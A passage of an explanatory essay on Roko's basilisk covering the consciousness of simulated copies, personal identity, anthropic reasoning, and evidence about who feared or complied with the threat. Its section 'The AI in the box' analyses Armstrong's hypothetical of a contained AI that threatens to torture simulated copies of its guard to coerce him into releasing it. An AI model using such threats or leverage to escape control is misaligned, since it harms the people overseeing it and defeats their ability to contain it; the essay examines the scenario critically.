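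The 88% is for the claim that at least some brain simulations could have experiences, but a particular copy might be too crude or run on the wrong kind of hardware. None of these figures is the probability that the basilisk's copies would suffer.

Opinions about language models are much more cautious. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin think it unlikely that current systems are conscious. They cite Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that a 5–10% probability of consciousness might be reasonable for the language models of the time.

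### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Suppose a superintelligence runs a perfect simulation of your brain and the simulated person screams. If functionalism is true, they scream because they are in pain, but if Seth is right, they scream only because the simulation accurately calculates what your brain would make you do. The scream is equally likely on either view, so if you thought there was a 30% chance that simulated people could feel, hearing it should not change your estimate.

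The same problem affects the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person. Schwitzgebel points out that existing models can pass easy versions, yet most experts are not persuaded that these models are conscious. A test strict enough to detect every difference from a human would be unfair, because even an intelligent alien would fail it. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026), Chalmers has surveyed the tests researchers use for humans, animals and machines, and thinks none can settle whether an AI is conscious.

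A simulation that failed to behave like the original person would be more informative than one that succeeded. If a detailed simulation of a person's neurons kept failing until researchers added the chemistry inside the cells, that would support Cao's claim that the chemistry matters. If a much simpler model behaved correctly, that would suggest that a brain's functions can be separated from its biology. Seth mentions new mathematical methods for measuring how well a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing its smaller details. If they showed that brain activity depended very little on those details, that would weaken one of his reasons for doubting that computers could be conscious.

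A well-tested theory of consciousness would help most. Schwitzgebel compares developing one to measuring temperature before there were reliable thermometers. Scientists started with how hot things felt, noticed that fluids expanded when heated, and used each kind of evidence to correct the other. Consciousness researchers could start with what healthy adults report, find brain activity and abilities that go with those reports, and then cautiously extend these measures to other animals. But a theory based on animals might not apply to computers, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect this work to give an answer before people have built machines that many consider conscious.

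### How doubt weakens the threat

People have to decide how much to fear the basilisk without knowing whether a simulated person could suffer. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a detailed simulation of your brain would suffer, and a 50% chance that the machine would make one instead of an imitation that felt nothing. The chance that the copy would feel its punishment is then 30%, so a punishment you would otherwise count as 1,000 units of harm should count as 300. The same discount applies to a promise to revive you and give you a happy life.

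If s is the chance that the copy can suffer, the earlier condition for helping (probability of punishment times harm exceeds cost, or p × D > c) becomes

p × s × D > c

When the punishment is a billion times as bad as the burden of helping, setting s at 30% raises the threshold for p from one in a billion to one in 300 million. This weakens the argument, but it won't reassure someone who already worries about tiny probabilities, because a punishment a little over three times as bad would restore the original threshold. Doubt about consciousness defeats this kind of argument only if s is practically zero, and current evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

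The effect is different in the version where you may already be a simulation. Suppose the AI runs 999 copies of you. If copies can feel, there is a 99.9% chance that you are one of them. If they can't, you must be the original, because you can feel. With s at 30%, the chance that you are a copy is about 30% by a simple calculation. Some philosophers would put it higher, because they think your being conscious at all is evidence that there are many conscious beings.

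People discount the threat according to how likely they think a simulated copy is to suffer. A simulation that felt nothing would therefore deter them just as well as one that suffered, as long as they believed it would suffer.

A machine that wanted to carry out its threat but cared about suffering would therefore have a good reason to use simulations that felt nothing, if it knew how to make them. Anyone who expected this would have less to fear from the benevolent machine in Roko's post. A machine that was indifferent to suffering would still want to save computing power. The people it had threatened would never see the simulation, so it would have little reason to simulate a brain in detail when a crude imitation would do.

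## Whether the copy would be you

Even if a superintelligence simulated a dead person in detail and the simulated person suffered, the threat would work only if someone alive today minded. Most people fear their own pain much more than a stranger's, so the strength of the threat depends largely on whether the copy would be you. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive, and their main views have very different implications for copies.

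### The same body or brain

On the biological view, you are a living organism, or perhaps just its brain, and you last as long as it does. A copy that a machine built after your death would be a new person who wrongly remembered having been you, however accurate the copy was and however many were made. The same applies to a living brain grown to match yours. But if the machine repaired and restarted your preserved brain, the person it revived would be you, because the brain would be your own. The machine could therefore punish someone whose brain had been frozen by reviving that brain, but not by scanning it and running a copy.

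In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that makes this view attractive. A captor tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first wipe your memory and give you somebody else's memories. Most people don't find either change comforting, so they seem to fear what will happen to their body even if their memories are gone. If that instinct is right, you needn't fear for a copy that has your memories but not your body. But Williams also showed that the instinct depends on how the case is described. If you describe much the same events as two people swapping bodies, it seems natural to say that each person goes where their memories go.

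### The same psychology

On the psychological view, you survive if someone in the future has your memories, character and intentions, and has them because you did. A copy made from a scan of your brain could meet this condition after your death. Its memories would come from yours through the scanner, an unusual kind of cause that many defenders of the view would accept.

A copy made from letters and recordings is a worse candidate for being you, because the machine would have to guess many of the copy's memories. Even if a guess were right, the copy would have the memory by luck and not because you had it. The psychological view has no exact standard for how much has to match.

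*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) describes a different problem, which arises if there are two copies. If continuing your psychology is enough to be you, then both copies are identical to you, and therefore to each other, so they must be one person. But they are in different places and will have different lives. For example, the machine might torture only one of them.

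Some defenders of the psychological view reply that you survive only if you have exactly one successor. A single tortured copy would then be you, but if another machine on a distant planet made a second copy, neither would be you. It seems implausible that the second copy could make so much difference to how frightened you should be.

*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* gives another answer, that nobody could make an exact duplicate. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics says that no process can copy an unknown quantum state. If being you required a match at that level, any copy the basilisk punished would be someone else. But nobody has shown that memory or character depends on such fine detail, and a brain's fine detail changes all the time without the person becoming someone else.

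### Parfit's view

In the best-known case from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarises, a teletransporter destroys your body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, with all your memories and personality traits. Parfit argued that what matters is the psychological connection between you and the replica, not whether the replica is really you. He thought that once you know how strong that connection is, you know everything important.

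Unlike identity, psychological connection can hold between you and two people at once, and it comes in degrees. Parfit's view implies that if the machine tortured an exact copy of you, you should be about as concerned as you would be about your own future pain. If it tortured two copies, you would have reason to be concerned about both. A copy with half your memories and a rough version of your character should concern you less, but still more than a stranger.

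But accepting Parfit's view may also make your own future seem less important. If ordinary survival consists only of these connections, you are only partly connected to the person who will have your name in 40 years. Parfit said he cared less about his own death after he came to believe this. Someone who agrees with him may come to feel the same moderate concern about the copy's torture as about their own old age.

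### Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky goes further than Parfit about exact copies. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he holds that an exact copy of you is you just as much as the instance reading this, because neither has a better claim to be the original. On this view you are a computation, and a computation can run in several places. An inexact copy runs a somewhat different computation, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

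RationalWiki traces the idea that a copy of you would be you to discussions on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, and suggests that many of the people distressed by the basilisk seem to have held it. It says that holding this view is in principle an arbitrary choice, and that it gives anyone who can copy you a good deal of power over you. The warning about power is fair, but if there is a fact about whether a copy would be you, choosing the more comfortable answer doesn't change it.

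Asking the copy whether it is you wouldn't settle the matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, which asked whether a whole-brain emulation could be genuine revival. One respondent answered that "Identity is as identity does", and that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would go on expressing enthusiasm. The emulation would do so even if the original had simply died. The paper also notes that some safety worries, such as having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests, may be more serious for people who think the emulation would be them. The basilisk is an extreme case of that worry.

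### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. About 1,000 to 1,600 answered each question below. The figures show the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer, and can add up to more than 100% because people could choose more than one.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2%, other 30.2% |
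| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2%, other 24.8% |
| Mind uploading (a digital emulation replaces the brain) | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other 18.4% |

(Dualists think that consciousness is not physical, identity theorists that it is a brain process, panpsychists that it exists throughout nature, and eliminativists that it doesn't exist.)

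When the survey asked about personal identity in general, 43.7% of respondents favoured the psychological view and 19.1% the biological view. Another 14.9% held that identity depends on a "further fact", such as a soul, that neither the body nor the psychology determines. If that last view is right, a machine could copy everything it could measure about you and still have no way to tell whether the copy was you.

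So more philosophers supported the psychological view than thought you could survive uploading. Those who accept the first but not the second may doubt that an emulation would be conscious, or think that the connection has to run through a brain. The basilisk's copy is a harder case than the survey's teletransporter or upload, because those both start from a living person, whereas the machine might be working from old emails. I expect fewer than 27.5% of philosophers would call that survival, though nobody seems to have asked them.

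### Caring about a stranger

The basilisk could still threaten someone who thinks a copy would be a different person, because the threat depends on what people care about beforehand, and many people care about strangers. Roko's intended victims were donors trying to protect people they would never meet. RationalWiki concludes that the basilisk is meaningless if you don't share Yudkowsky's view of copies, because you don't feel the simulated person's torture. That goes too far, since on either view nobody feels the torture now, as it would happen later and somewhere else.

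A machine could make up for your weaker concern for strangers by threatening more of them. If you care about a stranger's pain a hundredth as much as your own, a threat to torture 100 strangers should move you about as much as a threat to torture you. The machine could invent these victims, so it wouldn't have to reconstruct the dead, and it wouldn't matter whether a copy of you would be you. The victims would still have to be simulated people who could suffer.

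Unlike a selfish person, someone who would give in to the threat for the sake of strangers has to consider how that would affect all strangers. Giving in would help create a machine that tortures people to get its way, and would show that such threats work.

### The AI in the box

The arguments so far assume that you are the original and are worrying about somebody in the future. Armstrong's story of the boxed AI, from the first section, removes that assumption. The AI can communicate with its guard, Dave, only through text on a screen. As Dave is about to leave, the AI threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years.

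So far, Dave can ignore the threat if he doesn't care about copies. The AI then says it will put the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture only those who decide not to let it out. It asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

If the AI can do what it says, Dave can't conclude from its use of the future tense that he is the original. He might reason that the AI has only said what it *will* do, so the copies don't exist yet. But every copy would read the same sentence and could draw the same conclusion.

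Unlike the basilisk, this threat can work on someone who reasons causally, because if Dave is a copy, refusing will cause his own torture. He also doesn't need to believe that the copy would be him, because he is worried about the person now reading the screen.

Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* retells the story with a trillion minds, and with endless euphoria for the copies who open the box. The AI argues that you are almost certainly one of the copies. But this depends on the AI's word, and Vice notes that it is hard to tell whether an AI is lying when you don't know its motives. Armstrong anticipated this objection by asking readers to suppose they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. The AI would also need very detailed knowledge of Dave's brain, which it could hardly have got from a text conversation.

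Even then, Dave may have a good reason to refuse. A copy can't release anything, so the AI gets out only if the original releases it, and the original will probably make the same choice as the copies. If Dave always switches off an AI that threatens him, an AI that could simulate him accurately could predict that the threat would fail.

In a more elaborate defence, Dave promises that if he gets through this, he will have a friendly superintelligence run far more copies of the same scene and reward all those who refused. If the promise were credible, most people in Dave's position would be rewarded for refusing. But once Dave had got through it, he would know that he was the original and would have no selfish reason to have the simulations run. He would be like the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle who has already been paid for intending to drink a toxin and no longer has a reason to drink it.

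### Whether Dave should think he is a copy

Armstrong's story has a forerunner in philosophy, Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In it, Dr. Evil is safe in a battle station on the moon when he receives a message. Its senders have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender, although Elga admits to some discomfort with this result.

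Elga's principle is that if two people in the same world have indistinguishable experiences, and you know you are one of them, you should give each possibility equal weight. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like this treat uncertainty as if it were risk. When you toss a fair coin, you know that the chance of heads is 50%. Dr. Evil knows no such chance, and having no idea which person he is doesn't give him grounds for 50%. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles can lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases.

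If Weatherson is right, the boxed AI cannot give Dave a precise probability that he is a copy by telling him how many copies there are. Dave still isn't safe, because not knowing the odds of torture is not much better than knowing they are bad.

### A thousand copies

Elga's principle also assumes that the duplicate exists and is conscious. If you are unsure about that, you need some way to compare a world with many conscious copies of you and a world with none. Suppose you know that an AI has run 1,000 copies of you, and you think there is a 30% chance that such copies are conscious. There are 1,001 people having your experiences if the copies are conscious, and only one if they aren't.

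The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discusses two assumptions that people use in cases like this. The self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom formulated, tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class. Let the group be you and any conscious copies. You would find yourself in this group whether or not the copies were conscious, so being in it tells you nothing about them, and the 30% stays at 30%. The probability that you are a copy is then

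0.3 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 30%

The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence is evidence that there are many observers. You therefore weight each possibility by how many people it contains. The conscious-copies possibility gets 0.3 × 1,001, or 300.3, and the other gets 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. Copies make up 300 of the total of 301, so the probability that you are one is

300/301 ≈ 99.7%

This is how the two results change with the chance that copies are conscious:

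| Chance that copies are conscious | Chance you are a copy (self-sampling) | Chance you are a copy (self-indication) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

You can't be a copy if copies feel nothing, so the probability in the last row is zero on both assumptions. But on the self-indication assumption, this is reassuring only if you are extremely confident that copies feel nothing. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they feel something makes you as likely as not to be a copy.

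Even complete confidence would rule out only some kinds of simulation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that the main arguments that minds can run on any material are poor. He points out that this bears on whether we might be "pure" sims, whose minds are also simulated, as opposed to biological beings in a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*. A machine could still feed a simulated world to a living brain.

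### Which assumption to use

The self-sampling result depends on the choice of group. Suppose the group is all eight billion living humans plus any conscious copies. You would be about a thousand times more likely to find yourself with your exact experiences if the copies were conscious, because 1,001 members of the group would have them instead of one. Self-sampling would then also give 99.7%. Neal thinks the choice of group is arbitrary and so should not change what you believe about the world.

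The self-indication assumption avoids this problem but has another well-known one. Suppose two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts the assumption must think the first theory is a trillion times more probable, and would keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it. Bostrom rejected the assumption because he found this absurd.

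The same feature would make a believer in self-indication easy to threaten. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI is running a billion conscious copies of you, and that otherwise there are no copies. Self-indication weights each possibility by how many of you it contains, which makes it 99.9% likely that you are a copy. Under the narrow version of self-sampling, the probability is still about one in a million. This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that the mugger raises the number of victims to make you more likely to be one of them.

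Neal rejects both assumptions. He would treat everything you remember as evidence and ask only how probable it is that somebody with those memories exists. This usually gives the same answers as combining the two assumptions, and he argues that the case of the ten trillion species is not a good reason to reject those answers. There is no consensus. In a related puzzle, an experimenter wakes Sleeping Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She never remembers an earlier waking, and when she wakes she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. In the PhilPapers survey, 27.7% chose one-third, the answer self-indication implies, 18.6% chose one-half, and the rest gave some other answer.

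The astronomer David Kipping's *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) gets a result closer to the 30% than to the 99.7%. It examines Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably in one. Kipping gives equal starting weight to the possibilities that such simulations exist and that they don't, then averages over both. The probability that we are simulated stays below 50%, approaching it only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. If humanity began to run such simulations itself, the possibility that none exist would be ruled out, and it would become very likely that we were simulated.

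### Thinking about the basilisk as evidence

An anonymous LessWrong post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, argues that thinking about the basilisk is evidence that you are being simulated. It compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in ten thousand has ever wondered whether to help create a punishing simulator. In the second, people who decided to help have filled the universe with simulations of people wondering the same thing, and they punish those who decide against it. A randomly chosen person would be wondering about this with probability 0.0001 under the first hypothesis and nearly 1 under the second, so the fact that you are wondering about it favours the second by a factor of about 10,000.

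That factor multiplies the second hypothesis's initial probability, which the post doesn't give. If the hypothesis started at one in a billion, it is now at about one in 100,000. To end up more likely than not, it would have had to start at about one in 10,000, which is a high initial probability for a universe full of punishment simulations.

The evidence supports other simulators equally well, including a machine that simulates people thinking about the basilisk to study them and one that punishes everybody who gave in. The same reasoning applies to any rare thought. If one person in ten thousand is thinking about a certain defunct football club, that person has equally good evidence for a universe full of simulated fans. The post concedes that its reasoning favours any hypothesis on which most observers think as you do, but answers that the punishing simulators at least come with an explanation,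 since fear of punishment would lead people to create more of them.

This works like a chain letter, in which each person passes the threat on because they fear the previous sender. A commenter under the post pointed out that anyone who believed in the threat would be busy placating their own simulator, and long-dead people could do nothing for them. The post's author also came to doubt the calculation. Both hypotheses include exactly one observer who is the author personally, so perhaps neither makes the author's existence more likely. This is the dispute about reference classes again, and the argument is no more secure than the assumption made about them.

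### When the predictor simulates you

The possibility of being a copy also changes Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two*, a 2026 paper by Neal, argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail. A choice can depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, and general statistics about people won't capture such details. If functionalism is true, the simulated player is conscious, and the player can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation.

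Suppose the chances are equal. If you are the real player, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. The average gain from taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So causal decision theory, which normally recommends taking both boxes, now recommends taking one. If there is only a 30% chance that the simulation is conscious, the narrow self-sampling assumption gives a 15% chance that you are the simulation, and taking one box still yields $149,150 more on average than taking both. If the simulation can't be conscious, you know you are the real player and should take both.

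The calculation assumes that a simulated player, who will probably stop existing within minutes, cares how much money the real one gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care about someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to yours, especially when you might be that person. Players who cared only about themselves would decide as if they were real, and under causal decision theory they would take both boxes.

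Neal rejects the idea that the real and simulated players are the same person and must make the same choice. He thinks it is refuted by a case in which the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. Each player then does best by randomising, taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. This trivial gain exists only because the players randomise separately and sometimes choose differently.

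None of this gives the basilisk a better reason to punish. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation runs before the predictor fills the boxes, so the simulated player's choice can affect what goes in them. A machine that simulated people from its own past would do so after the originals had helped or refused. If you are one of those simulations, your donations cannot make the machine exist any sooner, though you would have a selfish reason to obey if you thought it would hurt you for refusing.

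## Whether anyone has given in to the threat

There is some evidence that the basilisk has distressed people, but nobody seems to have documented a case of someone working on AI, or donating a large sum to its development, out of fear of being punished. The closest case is Roko himself, who said he was carrying out his lottery scheme. This matters because punishing people is worthwhile only if the prospect of it makes enough people help who otherwise would not.

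### Reports of distress

In 2010 Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. He mentioned this to show that the threat could motivate people, so he had a reason to present it as strongly as he could. Later accounts made the distress sound more widespread. *Slate*'s 2014 article, as quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, reports Yudkowsky saying that Roko had given nightmares to several LessWrong users and brought them "to the point of breakdown". The notice Yudkowsky put in place of the post also mentioned psychological damage to some readers, so there may have been others, but nobody can check how many.

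The emails to RationalWiki are somewhat better evidence, because they came from the people affected. The editor who started the site's article on the basilisk later said that the emails were from LessWrong readers who were obsessing over the idea even though they knew intellectually that it was silly. The editor did not say how many people had written.

In *How do people stop spiraling about Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user who had opened a second account to avoid ridicule describes dread so strong that they could not sleep some nights. They worried that they might be living in a simulation run by an AI that was testing them, but also that the AI might punish people for giving in to blackmail. These fears left them in what they called "existential paralysis", and they did nothing to help the AI. They also pointed out that only a small minority of people are building advanced AI, and asked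 what an ordinary person is supposed to do about a demand they cannot meet.

Several replies repeated the standard objections. One commenter instead suggested that some people feel they must answer every possible counterargument before they can stop worrying, but that they could respond to the thought differently.

Other LessWrong users thought such cases were rare. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and that people who claimed to know who was affected did not know any such person. In 2015 Rob Bensinger, then writing for MIRI, said that other users had promptly rejected Roko's arguments. He added that websites described the basilisk as an argument for donating money but never gave an example of anyone using it that way. Bensinger had an interest in defending MIRI, but a single such example would have disproved this claim.

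### A survey of the community

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, which included a section on the basilisk. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on Roko's argument, 75 (5.1%) thought it was correct, 339 (23.1%) thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) thought it was wrong.

Even 5.1% is probably too high. Eight of the 75 said they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was, and in most surveys a few per cent of people agree with almost anything.

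About a fifth of respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of those said this was only because they worried about everything. Anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder made it much more likely. A separate question asked for the longest time people had ever spent worrying about it:

| Longest time spent worrying | People |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
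| Up to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

The survey's author wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure includes people who had never worried. Without them, the figure is 88%. Four people said they had worried for years, so for a few the distress was serious.

Respondents to the survey also reported their donations to MIRI, the organisation whose donors Roko had been writing about. Those who thought his argument was correct were about twice as likely to have donated as those who didn't, but the amounts they gave don't suggest compliance. They made up 5% of respondents and gave $6,601, about 5% of the total. That is an average of about $88 for each of the 75, whereas the machine Roko described would have required their whole disposable income.

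People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate, but their most common donation was ten dollars. The survey's author thought that anyone able to worry about the basilisk probably worries about AI in general, and would donate to MIRI for that reason. This seems likely, though the survey could not test it. The author also warned that one person lying about a large donation could distort the totals.

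All this evidence is thin, because the respondents chose to take part and did so six years after the post, by which time the people it had upset most might have left. The ban made better evidence harder to collect, because LessWrong users could not openly discuss their reactions on the site for five years. It also made the subject embarrassing. When users discussed adding a survey question about Yudkowsky's handling of the affair, one objected that people would be tempted to criticise him just to show that they were not in a cult.

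### The basilisk as implicit religion

Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines what kind of belief the basilisk involves, rather than how many people hold it. Scholars use the term implicit religion for commitments that work like religious ones among people who would not call themselves religious. Singler applies it to Roko's post, Yudkowsky's replies, press coverage and discussions on Reddit. She describes what the thought experiment borrows from older religious arguments, and argues that expecting a superintelligence with purposes of its own is a form of implicit religion. She finds this striking in a community that openly rejects religion and aims to perfect human reasoning.

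Her interpretation helps explain why the idea could frighten people who would laugh at a sermon about hell. But a religious form of belief doesn't imply obedience. In two of the Reddit threads she cites, from a forum devoted to the basilisk, the posters promise in their titles to slay it or reveal its flaw. They evidently cared about the idea, but they wanted to defeat it.

### LaSota and the Zizians

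Writers have connected the basilisk with Ziz LaSota, whom authorities describe as the leader of a group outsiders call the Zizians. In 2025 The New York Times reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, she "would be tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of all unfriendly AIs.

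This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat. His machine punishes people for doing too little to save the world, so giving in to it would mean donating more. LaSota feared that a coalition would punish her for trying to save the world, and she would have given in by stopping. Her fear is therefore evidence that someone can take ideas like Roko's seriously, but not that these ideas make people build AI.

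Authorities have linked the group to six deaths since 2022. According to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), one member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was later killed. A US border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont, and the other two dead were the parents of Michelle Zajko, who also belonged to the group. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that in February 2026 seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial.

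In June prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents, which she had already denied. Teresa Youngblut had pleaded not guilty to murder in the Vermont case. LaSota faces no charge over any of the deaths, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, and on 12 November she asked a judge to let her represent herself. Her lawyers have said she denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

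None of the alleged crimes would have brought a superintelligence any closer, even if prosecutors prove every charge. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, pointed to a broader belief than the basilisk. She told the Times that people who think AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody are already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

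### Jokes and accusations

Some people have complied with the basilisk as a joke. According to the press statement for the singer Grimes's 2018 song "We Appreciate Power", future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported their message and would be less likely to delete the listeners' offspring. Listening to the song satisfies this demand in a few minutes but does nothing useful for the machine.

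Critics of the AI industry use the idea more seriously. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) proposes that the basilisk explains the investor Peter Thiel's interest in both AI and doomsday. Its reason is that no other explanation comes to mind. This is a guess about Thiel's motives, and it would become evidence that he had given in to the threat only if he, or someone who knew his reasons, confirmed it.

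In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko responds to two Anthropic engineers who had warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone, one of whom put the chance above 10% within a decade. Burneko thinks most people in the industry who issue such warnings want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that the debate moves from whether to build it to how. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, where people are supposed to treat an imagined future as fixed and adapt to it, when they could decide together not to build the superintelligence at all.

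Burneko is too dismissive of present AI, which he compares to autocorrect, but his point about inevitability doesn't depend on that. People who build a dangerous machine because they are sure somebody else will build it anyway are reasoning rather like the frightened engineers in the section on the case for blackmail, though they need not expect any punishment. They may just want the machine to be in better hands, or want to be paid. So if this reasoning draws people into the industry, that isn't evidence that the basilisk's threat works.

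### Whether fear has moved anyone towards AI or away from it

A few people may have helped because of the threat without telling anyone. In the invented example from the section on blackmail, each extra helper was worth 5 units to the machine and each punishment used 0.02. With those numbers, the machine would gain more than it used on punishing the rest if the threat produced just seven extra helpers among the 1,521 survey respondents who said they knew what the basilisk was. A survey could easily miss seven people, particularly if they were embarrassed.

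But the idea has since reached far more people through news articles, songs and television, so a machine that punished everyone who knew of it and didn't help would have to punish many more people. If a million people know of the basilisk, the machine needs about 4,000 extra helpers for the threat to be worthwhile. Even if each punishment used a hundredth of the resources, it would need about 40. Nobody has identified even one person who helped because of the threat, unless Roko's lottery scheme counts.

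There is slightly more evidence that the basilisk has put people off building such an AI. Roko himself concluded that nobody should build the kind he feared. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky said that if he expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped it, he "would just build a different AI instead". Anyone with the skill to help the machine can do the same.

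These are only a couple of people, and Yudkowsky, who never believed the threat, was describing what he would do. Fear of AI in general has led some people to leave the industry. Jacob Coxon, one of the two engineers Burneko discusses, resigned from Anthropic, but his stated fear was that AI could kill everyone, so his resignation shouldn't be counted as a response to the basilisk.

### Whether suppressing the post did more harm

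According to LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk*, the ban backfired because it attracted outside websites to the subject and led them to assume that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. In the 2016 survey, only a fifth of those who said where they had come across the argument named Roko's post. Most of the others named RationalWiki, LessWrong's wiki, Reddit or word of mouth.

Some users defended Yudkowsky's decision to delete the post, though not how he did it. One argued that even if Roko's version was wrong, it was unwise to invite a forum full of people interested in decision theory to look for a version that worked. Another compared Yudkowsky to a safety engineer, who adds precautions even after failing to find a fault. The usual reply was that engineers find faults by letting others examine the design, and that secrecy leaves the faults in place.

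Another defence is that we hear only about the censorship that fails. A commenter recalled that a technology forum on Reddit had used a bot to remove every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. A quiet deletion might have worked on the basilisk too, but Yudkowsky had already shouted at Roko in public. Bensinger argued that a public scolding was the wrong response if someone might have repaired the argument, and that there was little reason to keep banning the topic if nobody could.

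The ban also seems to have created some of the fear it was meant to prevent. One LessWrong user guessed that fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk, while a larger number avoided it just in case because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. The editor who had been getting emails from worried readers said none had arrived since RationalWiki published its article. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that reading the counterarguments helped some people. Open discussion doesn't reassure everybody, as the sleepless writer on LessWrong shows.
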